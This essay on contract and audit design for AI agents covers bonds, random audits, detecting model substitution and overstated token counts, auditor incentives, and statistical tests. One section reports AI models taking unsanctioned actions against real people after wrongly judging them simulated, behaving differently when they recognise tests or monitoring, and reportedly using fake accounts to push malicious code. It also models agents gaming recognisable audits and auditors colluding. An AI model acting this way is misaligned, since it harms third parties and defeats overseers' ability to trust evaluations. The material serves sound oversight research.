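A programmatic contract can solve part of the commitment problem. Before the job starts, each side submits the hash of a secret number. After delivery, both reveal their numbers, and the contract's program combines them to decide whether to audit. Neither side can predict or steer the result, and a side that refuses to reveal its number loses by default. The buyer should deposit the audit fee at the start, so it can't save money by cancelling the audit. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) offers a solution that needs no cryptography. A government that hands its audit policy to a manager,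 with a simple reward based on public totals, can do as well as one that can commit fully. It can't do as well by keeping control and committing directly to the same totals.

A fixed audit budget weakens the threat in another way. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984) point out in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors* that one taxpayer's chance of an audit then depends on how the others behave. Suppose a buyer has 100 workers and can afford to audit 10 failed jobs. If all the workers are careful, about 5 jobs fail and the buyer can audit every one, so the workers have reason to stay careful. If all are careless, about 40 fail and the buyer can audit only a quarter of them, well below the 62.5% needed to deter carelessness, so they have reason to stay careless. The audit rate falls below 62.5% once more than about 31 workers are careless. This is a particular danger with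 AI agents, because a single update to a widely used model could make that many workers careless at once.

### How large a penalty can be

If penalties had no limit, a principal could spend almost nothing on audits. Townsend noted that when an agent can suffer without limit, the principal can make the audit probability as small as it likes, but not zero, because then nothing would discourage lying. Work from Caltech describes the absurd conclusion of early studies of tax evasion that an efficient government would torture and hang the few cheats it caught. Later models require that taxes and fines together never exceed a person's income.

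A bond sets a similar limit. With a bond of 5, the buyer in the records job would have to audit every job, and with a bond of 100 it would audit only 5% of them. The buyer can also increase the stake without a larger bond by withholding the fee until it has decided whether to audit. A careless worker that it catches then loses 30 instead of 20, so the audit rate falls from 25% to 17%.

Larger bonds have a less obvious drawback when audits make mistakes, which is that careful workers lose their bonds less often but lose more each time. With the audits that catch 80% and falsely condemn 5%, a careful worker loses 0.33 per job on average whatever the size of the bond, because a larger bond means fewer audits. A careful worker loses a bond of 20 about once in 60 jobs, and a bond of 100 about once in 300. With the larger bond, a small firm might go out of business before its losses average out.

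When penalties are limited, the buyer also needs to know how much the worker could gain from a breach. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) observes that an effective audit scheme usually requires either extensive knowledge of the agents or the power to punish them heavily. If carelessness might save the worker 8 instead of 5, the buyer has to audit 40% of jobs to be safe with a bond of 20, but only 8% with a bond of 100.

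Bonds may also have to grow relative to fees as AI makes work cheaper. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automated work is falling quickly while the cost of checking it depends on scarce human time. Suppose the audit cost in the records job stayed at 4 and the bond at 20, but every other amount fell to a tenth. Carelessness would save only 0.5, so the buyer would audit 2.5% of jobs, at an average cost of 0.1 per job. Auditing would still cost a tenth of the fee, but the bond would be 20 times the fee instead of twice. It is unclear whether agents' owners would tie up that much money for small jobs.

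The limit on penalties is even tighter when an agent can discard its identity. Suppose the contract sets a fine of 100, payable after the audit, and a new identity costs 2. A worker caught by the audit can abandon its identity and lose only 2. Since carelessness saves it 5, no audit rate will deter it. Only money that the contract already holds counts in full as a penalty. Each open job also needs its own bond. If one bond of 20 covered ten jobs at once, a worker could save 50 by being careless on all of them and lose at most 20.

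Exclusion from future work, like a bad reputation, deters an agent less when it can easily start again under a new identity. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* treats future permissions, such as access to tools or transactions, as a way to reward or discipline an agent's current behaviour. A buyer can make starting again less attractive by giving newcomers little access at first, though this also burdens honest newcomers.

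### Catching a provider that serves a cheaper model

A company that sells access to a language model could break its contract by answering some requests with a cheaper model and charging for the advertised one. This is hard to detect because the buyer receives only text, and no single response proves the substitution. Honest providers also use different settings, so their responses differ too.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed an audit for this problem. The auditor needs its own copy of the advertised model, so the method suits models whose weights are public. It works as follows:

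1. Send the provider 200 ordinary prompts and collect one response to each.
2. Use the local copy to measure how surprising each response is. The score is *z* = *S* ÷ √*V*, where *S* is the response's surprise in excess of what the model would expect from its own writing, and *V* is the variance of that amount.
3. Find the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's choices are) at which the scores add up to about zero. This removes differences that affect all the responses, such as the provider's choice of settings.
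4. Count the responses that still score above 3.
5. Flag the provider if the count exceeds a threshold. The auditor sets the threshold beforehand by running the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, so that none of them would trigger more than about 5% false alarms.

The audit falsely flagged each of 26 ordinary honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a simulated provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the audit caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Two earlier tests, calibrated against the same range of honest configurations, caught none of the 10% substitutions in the comparison that used short responses.

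A buyer can use these error rates to work out a penalty. Suppose the buyer spends $1,000 a month, and the provider saves half the price of each request it sends to the cheaper model. The table uses the results for long responses from one pair of models, Qwen3.8-27B and its predecessor Qwen3.6-27B. In this setting, the false alarm rate for honest providers was at most 0.2%.

| Requests substituted | Provider's monthly saving | Chance that an audit flags it | Penalty needed with one audit a month |
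|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 | 19% | $133 |
| 10% | $50 | 69% | $73 |
| 25% | $125 | 98% | $128 |

The smallest fraud requires the largest penalty because, as the fraud shrinks, the chance of catching it falls faster than the profit. A penalty based on the 10% case would not deter a provider from substituting 5%. Because the audit is so cheap, the buyer can audit every month and ask for a modest bond, whereas in the records job it was better to audit rarely and hold a large one.

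The audit largely missed substitution with long responses from the same predecessor when they came from its developer's own platform. It flagged at most 7% of these cases, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. At that rate, the penalty for substituting 25% would have to exceed $1,800. The audit also flagged one provider that openly added its own instructions to every prompt, in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones. Repeating the audit would not clear that provider, because its settings would cause the same alarm each time. The contract should therefore list the added instructions, settings and numerical precision that the provider may use, and the auditor should include them when setting the threshold.

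*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check, without the model's weights, whether a relay (a reseller of access to models) is serving the model it advertises. The auditor makes five simple requests, such as to pick a number or a colour, 50 times each and compares the pattern of answers with 5,000 earlier answers from a trusted source. In tests where the relay replaced the advertised model completely, at least 99.5% of decisions were correct for each of the four advertised models examined with this number of requests. An audit of one of those four cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $0.96 to collect the trusted answers once.

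This method is more sensitive to settings. Some small changes, such as adding a neutral instruction or changing the length limit, caused frequent false alarms. For GPT-6 Sol, larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, caused a false alarm every time. A relay could also learn to recognise the five questions and send only those to the genuine model. Ordinary prompts reduce this risk because the relay can't easily tell them from the buyer's normal requests.

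The number of queries needed rises steeply as fraud becomes rarer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the formula

*m* = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε*q*)

where ε is the share of requests that the provider substitutes, *q* is the chance that a substituted response gives itself away, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the fraud. In its test, a provider ran a small model at 4-bit precision, which is cheaper, instead of 16-bit. On a well-chosen question, *q* was 0.42, so about 72 queries were enough to have a 95% chance of catching a provider that did this for 10% of requests. For 1% of requests, the buyer would need more than 700. On a less revealing question, *q* was only 0.06, too low to separate the two versions reliably.

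The adjudicator still needs evidence that a flag is justified. The scoring in *API-TAIL* gives identical results each time it runs on the same responses, so an adjudicator can repeat the calculation. The scores do not show whether the responses came from the provider, so the provider should sign its responses. The provider could instead prove cryptographically that it ran the right model, without revealing the model. But Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured an overhead of 110 to 190 times for one common type of operation inside these models, so occasional statistical audits require far less computation.

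### Overstated token counts

A provider that charges per token can also serve the right model but report too many tokens. The same text can often be split into tokens in several ways, so the buyer cannot tell from the response alone whether the count is right. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit that starts with a score of 1 and, after each response, multiplies it by 1 + λ*E*, where *E* is the new evidence of overstatement and λ is the weight the auditor gives it. The audit flags the provider as soon as the score grows large enough. The paper proves that, under stated conditions, the chance of ever flagging an honest provider stays below a limit that the auditor chooses in advance.

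That guarantee is valuable in a long contract. A buyer that ran a separate test with a 5% false alarm rate every month for 20 months would have a 64% chance of accusing an honest provider at least once. With the running score, it could check every response over the same period and keep the total chance of a false accusation at 5%.

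## Keeping auditors accurate and honest

The audit rates calculated so far assume that the auditor examines the work and reports what it finds. But an AI auditor has computing costs, makes mistakes, and belongs to a firm that may want more business from one of the parties. Suppose the buyer in the records job pays 4 for an audit, and the auditor spends 3 of that on comparing records with their sources. An auditor on a flat fee could save the 3 by reporting "careful" without opening a file. Its report would usually be right, because the threat of an audit keeps most workers careful. If the auditor instead earned a bonus for each breach it reported, it could profit by reporting breaches without looking for any.

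### Planting careless work

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that gives the monitor a reason to check. Rahman's 2010 draft opens with a restaurant owner who hires someone to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. On some nights the owner secretly takes money out. The employee earns the wage by reporting a mismatch on those nights and no mismatch on the others, so they have to count to know which report earns it. Airport security agencies similarly superimpose images of bombs on screeners' displays.

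The full version adds a worker who receives secret instructions. In the records job, with careless work planted in one audited job in ten, it would run as follows:

1. A program draws an instruction at random for each audited job, "careful" nine times in ten and "careless" once, and sends it only to the worker. All other jobs get the instruction "careful", so the worker can't tell which jobs face an audit.
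2. The auditor compares the records with their sources and reports which kind of work it found.
3. The auditor earns 3.33 for reporting careful work where the instruction was "careful", 30 for reporting careless work where it was "careless", and nothing if its report and the instruction differ.
4. A worker told to be careful loses its pay if the auditor reports carelessness. A worker told to be careless just recovers its cost of 1.

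If looking costs the auditor *c* and a share μ of the instructions are "careful", step 3 pays *c* ÷ μ for a correct "careful" and *c* ÷ (1 − μ) for a correct "careless". For example, with *c* = 3 and μ = 0.9, an auditor that always answers "careful" earns 0.9 × 3.33 = 3 on average, and one that always answers "careless" earns 0.1 × 30 = 3. An auditor that looks earns 6 and spends 3, so it also nets 3. Slightly larger payments make looking the best choice.

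The average audit now costs the buyer 6 instead of 4. If the auditor puts down a deposit of 2 and loses it after a wrong answer, the buyer can pay 2 less for each right answer, which brings the average back to 4. Honest mistakes raise the price again. If a diligent auditor catches 80% of careless jobs and wrongly rejects 5% of careful ones, the payments have to rise to 4.44 and 40.

Planted carelessness also wastes work, since a careless job yields a joint gain of 3 instead of 10. The loss averages about 0.18 per job when 25% of jobs are audited. Rahman notes that a harmless instruction would work as well, such as telling the worker to change the colour of his socks. A buyer of data work could slip old careless jobs into the auditor's queue, though this would require extra audits.

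An auditor earns nothing for reporting genuine carelessness, where the instruction was "careful", but it can't tell such a job from a planted one. Reporting "careless" pays 30 if the job was planted, and hiding the problem pays 3.33 if it wasn't, so reporting honestly earns more on average whenever more than one in ten careless jobs is planted. If a tenth of the jobs in the queue are planted, this holds even when nearly every other worker is careless.

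### Where the scheme breaks down

The reward for catching a plant grows as plants become rarer. If one audited job in a hundred were a plant, the reward would be 300. If nobody can pay the auditor more than 20 for one report, at least 15% of audited jobs must be plants. Rahman calls the ideal in which everyone works and almost nobody checks "virtually enforceable", meaning that the parties can get as close to it as they like, but only with payments that grow without limit.

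Someone other than the worker and the auditor must also control the instructions. Rahman points out that a monitor who paid the worker's wages would never confirm that the worker had earned them. A buyer that chose the plants and paid the auditor could misstate an instruction to avoid paying, so the buyer should publish a hash of the instructions before the audits start.

The scheme does not need a second auditor to watch the first. If the auditor finds a cheaper method whose reports are statistically identical to those of a full check, whatever the worker does, that method detects carelessness just as well and nobody needs to prevent it. If the reports differ, payments can penalize the difference. The scheme does require that the worker have no alternative that looks the same as work to the monitor and is never less pleasant. In one of Rahman's examples, the worker can play solitaire, which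 meets both conditions, so no contract of this kind can make him work. The records job would have the same problem if the worker found a shortcut that the auditor's comparison could not detect.

Collusion is the most serious weakness. If the worker tells the auditor its instruction, both can skip the effort, which saves them 8 per job between them. Rahman shows how to remove the worker's reason to give the instruction away, but not how to stop the auditor buying it when there is only one worker. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies chains in which each guardian watches the next. It finds that the guardians cannot be kept honest if neighbours can bargain away punishments and if rewards and punishments are limited. This result assumes that guardians have no ethical motives, which may be too pessimistic for some models. The assumption is fair for two firms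 that can settle in private, so the parties should choose an auditor with no other dealings with the worker's owner and restrict contact between their agents during the job.

### How accurate AI auditors are

An auditor with perfect incentives can still be wrong. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI auditor on agents that operate phones and computers. After an agent finishes, the auditor looks around the device, lists the task's requirements, and chooses what to inspect, such as a screen, a file or an application's database. Every finding must cite an inspection that the auditor actually made. The auditor can use the agent's claim to have finished as a guide to where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met.

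The comparison below is with a simpler judge model that sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. The counts are calculated from the rates Sun and colleagues report. Their "false positive" is a failed task that the auditor accepts, which in a contract is a missed breach, not a false accusation.

| Tasks | Auditor | Completed tasks rejected | Completed tasks left undecided | Failed tasks accepted |
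|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | Final screenshot | 10 of 33 | 0 | 6 of 41 |
| Phone apps | VeriCUA | 0 of 33 | 4 | 3 of 41 |
| Desktop software | Final screenshot | 40 of 160 | 0 | 56 of 201 |
| Desktop software | VeriCUA | 4 of 160 | 42 | 28 of 201 |
| Scientific software | Final screenshot | 16 of 40 | 0 | 32 of 129 |
| Scientific software | VeriCUA | 3 of 40 | 13 | 7 of 129 |

VeriCUA's accuracy is 91% on phones, 80% on desktops and 86% on scientific software if abstentions count as failures, and 95%, 89% and 92% on the tasks it decided. For someone setting penalties, the low number of false accusations matters more than either set of figures, and it depends on letting the auditor abstain. Suppose a contract fined agents on the desktop tasks. Treating "undecided" as a breach would catch 86% of failures but also fine 29% of the agents that had succeeded, a gap of 57 percentage points.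 Fining only on a definite finding of failure would catch about 68% of failures and fine 2.5% of the agents that had succeeded, a gap of 65 points. Because the second gap is wider, the more lenient rule also deters better.

VeriCUA needs two separate refutations before it marks a requirement as unmet, and evidence of the actual state before it marks one as met. A recording may provide neither. For example, a screenshot can show edited text without showing whether the agent saved the file. VeriCUA then marks the requirement as unknown rather than guessing. On recorded web tasks, it could settle 33% of cases from screenshots alone and 75% when the recording also included structured descriptions of each page. Overall accuracy stayed at 80% because, in these tests, a quick initial judgement was used wherever the evidence was insufficient. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but nobody should lose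 a bond under a contract because of such a judgement.

These inspections use a lot of tokens and time. VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per phone task, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for a checking program that a model wrote for the task. On recordings, it used 150,000 to 378,000 tokens, roughly ten times as many as a judge that reads the recording once. Its accuracy on recordings with human labels was 87% overall but 70% on a hard subset, and disputed jobs are probably more like the hard ones.

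Some of an auditor's apparent errors are actually errors in the reference answers. VeriCUA accepted 28 desktop tasks that the benchmark's official checker had marked as failed. Sun and colleagues estimate that in about 18 of them, the agent had succeeded and the checker was wrong. Anyone who pays auditors for matching a reference answer therefore has to check the reference too.

The agents and the auditor in these live tests ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the results can't show whether an auditor is lenient towards its own model family. A buyer can measure this by having auditors from two families check the same set of failed jobs, which includes work by agents from each family. Suppose auditor A accepts 20% of its own family's failures and 10% of the other family's, while auditor B accepts 10% of each. B's equal rates suggest that both sets of failures are equally hard to detect,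 so A's higher rate for its own family suggests favouritism. If B also accepted 20% of the failures by A's family, those failures might just be harder to detect.

### Why three auditors may be worth little more than one

Hiring several auditors and following the majority seems an obvious way to reduce errors. Take auditors that each miss 20% of careless jobs and condemn 5% of careful ones. If three of them err independently, the majority misses a careless job with probability

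3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

and condemns a careful one only 0.7% of the time. If the three are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is no better than one auditor. In between, suppose that with probability ρ all three share a single verdict, and that otherwise they err independently. The correlation between any two auditors' errors is then ρ.

| Auditors | Careless jobs missed | Careful jobs condemned |
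|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 5% |
| Three, correlation 0 | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Three, correlation 0.5 | 15.2% | 2.9% |
| Three, correlation 0.8 | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Three, correlation 1 | 20% | 5% |

A correlation of 0.5 between auditors removes about half the benefit of using several. If the buyer averages the scores of *n* auditors with correlation ρ, they are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent auditors, so three auditors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to one and a half independent ones.

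Running the same judge repeatedly adds very little accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that a judge that reads each recording once was 82.2% accurate with one run and 83.5% accurate with ten. Three runs of VeriCUA, all relying on code and structured data, agreed with the answer key on about 81% of a set of phone tasks that included the cases where runs had disagreed. Adding a run that examined images raised this to 87%. These runs all used the same underlying model, so the gain came from the new kind of evidence. The results do not show how often auditors built on different models make the same errors. A buyer would have to measure that on jobs whose true quality it knows.

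Having three auditors examine every audited job is poor value, even if they are independent. The buyer in the records job could reduce random audits from 33% of jobs to 28%, but each audit would cost 12, so spending would rise from 1.33 to 3.38 per job. If the buyer instead asks two more auditors only when the first reports carelessness, and takes the bond if at least one of them agrees, spending is about 1.44 per job. A careful worker's average loss from false findings also falls from 0.33 to 0.03, though only to 0.18 if the auditors' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

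### Audited agents that recognise a test

All these error rates measure how well an auditor judges the work it sees, but that work may be unrepresentative if the worker knew it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that in July 2026, models it was testing took unsanctioned actions against real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in other companies' models and recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation.

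Good behaviour in an audit is harder to interpret when the model may know it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

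*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's December report, finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an account from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

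A worker's behaviour during an audit it can recognise is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves under a contract when it isn't being audited. Suppose a worker is careful whenever it recognises a test job and careless otherwise, and that the tests always catch carelessness. Its chance of passing 20 tests is about one in a million if it recognises half of them, 12% if it recognises 90%, and 82% if it recognises 99%. In the last case, a worker that is always careful is only 1.2 times as likely to pass all 20 as this one.

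Audits also deter carelessness less when the worker can recognise them. In the records job, error-free random audits of 25% of jobs would no longer be enough. If the worker can recognise 80% of the audited jobs while doing them, a job that looks ordinary has only a 6.25% chance of being audited, and the worker profits from being careless on it. To make careful work worthwhile again, the buyer would have to audit 62.5% of all jobs, which raises the cost of auditing from 1 to 2.5 per job.

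### Comparing the remedies

The cheapest way to keep agents from recognizing which jobs will be audited is to select those jobs at random after delivery. Nothing in a job can then reveal whether an audit will follow, and auditing 25% of jobs is enough again. The buyer must use the same tools, permissions and logging for every job, since any difference could signal an audit.

The buyer can also audit ordinary completed work, which gives better evidence than any special test because the audited jobs are a random sample of the jobs the buyer cares about. If the records needed for the audit no longer exist, though, an auditor like VeriCUA will have to abstain. Audits also find harm only after it happens, so the buyer still needs tests beforehand for a job that could do irreversible damage. Failing such a test is informative, but the buyer should treat a pass as provisional.

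Planting jobs that contain known breaches makes the auditor inspect the work, which neither remedy does, but the plants must resemble real breaches. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of fabricated violations, depending on how the researchers generated them. Carelessly done jobs that earlier audits uncovered are therefore better plants than invented ones, although they over-represent the mistakes that auditors already know how to find.

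Using auditors built on different models reduces honest errors and makes bribery more expensive, because a worker has to bribe more than one auditor. It doesn't help if every auditor reads the same incomplete log. A buyer with money for only one extra check should usually spend it on a different source of evidence rather than on an auditor built on a different model.

Paying auditors a bounty for each finding that a later check confirms discourages false accusations. It also rewards them for discovering real breaches, which Rahman's contract does not do. However, a fixed bounty alone stops covering the cost of auditing once it has made careless work rare. A perfect auditor that spends 3 on each job needs a bounty of 15 per confirmed finding to break even if 20% of jobs are careless, and 300 if 1% are. Adding a small bounty to a system of planted jobs avoids this problem, because the payments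 tied to planted jobs cover the cost of auditing. Whoever confirms a finding should not know what the original auditor reported, since a reviewer who does may simply agree.

An auditor may also stay silent out of fear. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a monitor whose reports nobody can verify and an agent that can threaten to retaliate. If the principal acts on every report and never without one, the agent can work out what the monitor said and retaliate. A large worker firm might retaliate against an AI auditor by withdrawing its other business from the auditor's owner. If the buyer also investigates some unreported jobs at random, it is harder for the firm to tell whether the auditor accused it.

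## Telling a breach from bad luck

A job can go wrong even when the worker did everything it promised. In the records job, 5% of jobs done carefully fail the acceptance test, and an honest auditor will report those failures too. When only one worker handled the job, the adjudicator has to decide whether a failure came from the worker's conduct or its surroundings.

How hard it is to tell a breach from bad luck depends on what the worker promised. If it promised a result, such as 990 of the 1,000 records matching their sources by Friday, the adjudicator only has to count the matches. A worker that delivers 980 is in breach however careful it was, unless the contract allows an excuse. If the worker promised effort instead, such as comparing every record with its source, a bad result alone isn't a breach, and the adjudicator has to infer what the worker did. A promise of a result is easier to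 judge, but the worker will charge for bearing the risk of bad luck. Some definitions of compliance fall between the two. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, for example, counts agents as compliant if their way of working satisfies the contract with high probability, which allows for accidental shortfalls.

Some failures come from mistaken beliefs rather than carelessness or bad luck. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that responds sensibly to its pay but misunderstands how its environment works. In the paper's simulations, the agent earned less than it expected. A worker that wrongly believes the newest source file is always the right one would repeat the mistake in every job. A larger penalty would not help, because the worker thinks it is already doing what the contract pays for. If the failures continue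 after the buyer corrects that belief, carelessness becomes a more plausible explanation.

### One failed test

Suppose 10% of workers are careless. Out of 100 workers, about 4 of the 10 careless ones fail the test, along with 4.5 of the 90 careful ones. The probability that a worker who failed was careless is therefore

4 ÷ (4 + 4.5) = 47%

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so this worker would narrowly avoid liability. If 12% of workers were careless, the figure would be 52% and the worker would lose. The verdict would depend on a guess about how many other workers are careless, which is a good reason not to take a bond over a single failed test.

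Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) point out in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* that when a provider substitutes a cheaper model, customers will blame any poor answers on the randomness of language models, which benefits the provider.

### Twenty jobs and the selective shirker

More jobs make the evidence much stronger. Over 20 independent jobs, a careful worker fails one on average and an always careless worker fails eight. Suppose the adjudicator finds a breach after four or more failures. The chance of wrongly condemning a careful worker is 1 minus its chances of zero, one, two and three failures:

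1 − (0.358 + 0.377 + 0.189 + 0.060) = 1.6%

The chance of missing an always careless worker, which is its chance of three or fewer failures, is also 1.6%.

A worker that is careless in only three of the 20 jobs is much harder to catch, because it fails only 2.05 jobs on average. To find its chance of four or more failures, take each possible number of failures among the three careless jobs and multiply its probability by the chance that the 17 careful jobs supply the rest:

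(0.216 × 0.009) + (0.432 × 0.050) + (0.288 × 0.208) + (0.064 × 0.582) = 12%

| Failures needed for a finding | Careful worker condemned | Always careless worker missed | Worker careless in 3 jobs caught | Penalty that deters any amount of carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 0.05% | 65% | 136 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 0.4% | 33% | 109 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 12% | 268 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 5.1% | 3% | 1,273 |

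The last column assumes that the worker learns its test results only after all 20 jobs. Being careless on every job would save the worker 100, and with a threshold of four, a penalty of 103 is enough to deter that. But being careless on one job saves 5 and raises the chance of a finding by only 1.9 percentage points, so deterring it takes a penalty of 268. A test that separates careful workers from careless ones very well can therefore still be poor at deterring occasional carelessness. A larger sample helps. In one setting in *API-TAIL*, the chance of catching a provider that substituted 10% of its responses rose from 69% with a sample of 200 responses to 93% with 400.

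### Setting the threshold

An adjudicator that wants to keep the total cost of its errors low should find a breach when the probability of carelessness, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the probability of care, multiplied by the cost of a false accusation. If 10% of workers are always careless and the rest always careful, the odds of carelessness after *k* failures in 20 jobs are

(1 ÷ 9) × 8^*k* × (0.60 ÷ 0.95)^(20 − *k*)

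This gives odds that the worker was careless of 0.29 after four failures (a probability of 23%) and 3.7 after five (79%). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold should be five. Four is better only if missing a careless worker is at least 3.4 times as bad as condemning a careful one. That could be true for a buyer deciding whether to keep hiring a worker at a price of 10, because each later careless job turns the buyer's gain of 6 into a loss of 6. It is less likely to be true if a finding of breach would bankrupt the worker.

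A designer setting penalties must instead consider how much each threshold discourages carelessness. *Delegated Classification* (2023) shows that, with two possible actions, the smallest top payment that induces good work is the worker's saving from doing bad work divided by the difference between how often the evidence triggers payment after good work and after bad work. For one records job, this is 5 ÷ 0.35 = 14.29, the bonus calculated earlier. Saig and colleagues extend this link between contracts and statistical tests to cases where the worker has several ways to cut corners. The test must then be able to detect whichever one is hardest to distinguish from proper work.

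In the records job, a threshold of three needs the smallest penalty. If the buyer holds the bonds from all 20 jobs until the end, it has 400, which is enough for a threshold of three or four but not five. Over the 20 jobs, a careful worker loses 8.2 on average with a threshold of three and only 4.3 with a threshold of four, but the rare loss is much larger at four.

### Tests that can stop early

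With a fixed sample, the buyer has to wait for all 20 results even if the first six jobs fail. A sequential test, like the audit of overstated token counts, updates a score after each job and can stop at any time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) traces the method to a 1945 test by the statistician Abraham Wald. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8, and each pass multiplies it by 0.60 ÷ 0.95 = 0.63. If the adjudicator finds a breach only when the score reaches 20, a worker that is always careful has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever being found in breach, however long the contract lasts.

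In the records job, this test catches a worker that is always careless after about seven jobs on average. Within 20 jobs, it catches 97% of such workers and wrongly flags 2.4% of careful ones. But it is no better at catching workers that are careless in only some jobs. If a worker is careless in fewer than about 37% of its jobs, its score tends to fall over time. A test designed to detect carelessness in 15% of jobs would need more than 130 jobs on average.

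False alarms accumulate when a monitor repeats an ordinary test instead of using a sequential one. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that a common way of monitoring AI judges, repeating a test at the 5% significance level whenever a new result arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. A valid sequential test can still fail to reach a verdict. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, one such test needed about 28 queries on average to detect a provider that answered 30% of requests with a different-sized model from the same family. When only the temperature setting differed, the test almost never reached a verdict within 200 queries.

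Contracts designed for a fixed period can also fail when the buyer may stop at any time, as Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*. If the provider is paid only when every task succeeds, and the buyer leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid and has no reason to use the better model. Paying for each success can fail too. Suppose a buyer in the records job stops after the first pass. The worker collects one bonus whether it is careful or not, but it spends an average of 6 ÷ 0.95 = 6.32 to earn it carefully and only 1 ÷ 0.60 = 1.67 to earn it carelessly, so no bonus, however large, would make care worthwhile. Velasevic and colleagues prove that, among contracts that work for every stopping rule, the one with the smallest budget bases payment on a running likelihood ratio, like the sequential score.

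### Punishing when nobody cheated

If penalties make every worker careful, then any worker the adjudicator finds in breach was unlucky. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, explain why the parties must punish anyway. They model a cartel whose members agree to limit production to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, and the price can fall because a firm cheated or because demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and when the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period.

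In equilibrium nobody cheats, and everybody knows that a low price means weak demand. The firms still start a price war, because if they ignored low prices, each could overproduce without consequence. They must set the trigger price and the length of the price war so that a firm's gain from producing slightly more equals its expected loss from the higher risk of a price war. In an example from Green and Porter, which uses figures close to estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, price wars start about once a year and last ten weeks.

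A buyer without a bond could use the same approach by refusing to hire a worker for a while after a failed test. Suppose the price is 10 and the worker values each future job at 99% of the one before. A five-job suspension would cost the worker about 15.6 in profit. Carelessness raises the chance of suspension by 35 percentage points, so its expected cost is 5.5, slightly more than the 5 the worker saves by being careless. A four-job suspension would be too short to deter carelessness.

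Even a careful worker fails about once every 20 jobs, so it would spend a fifth of its time suspended, and a fifth of the joint gain would be lost. Taking a bond avoids this loss because it only moves money from one party to the other. The cartel cannot do the same, because its members cannot tell which firm to fine. As with audits, the buyer may be tempted not to carry out its threat, so a program should impose the suspension automatically.

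### Reviews over a long relationship

Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, offers a less wasteful arrangement for parties that expect to deal with each other for a long time. The principal pays a constant wage for *R* periods and then counts the successes. If *a* is the success rate expected from proper effort, the agent passes the review when

successes ≥ *aR* − *B*

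where *B* is a margin for bad luck. After a pass, a new review period begins. After a failure, the parties go back for a while to the less efficient deal they would have made if they had met only once. The agent threatens to do the same if the principal stops paying the agreed wage, so the arrangement needs no court.

Radner makes the margin grow faster than the square root of the number of periods, but more slowly than the number itself. The effect of luck tends to grow with the square root, so as the number of periods rises, the chance of failing an honest agent and the share of periods in which an agent can slack both shrink towards zero. In the records job, a quota of 17 passes in 20 leaves a margin of 2, and a worker who was careless in about 29% of jobs would use that up on average. Over 1,000 jobs, a quota of 930 leaves a margin of 20. Careful workers would still fail the review less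 than 1% of the time, but a worker would now use up the margin on average by being careless in only 6% of jobs. Radner proves that if both sides care enough about the future, such reviews can bring them as close as they like to the efficient outcome.

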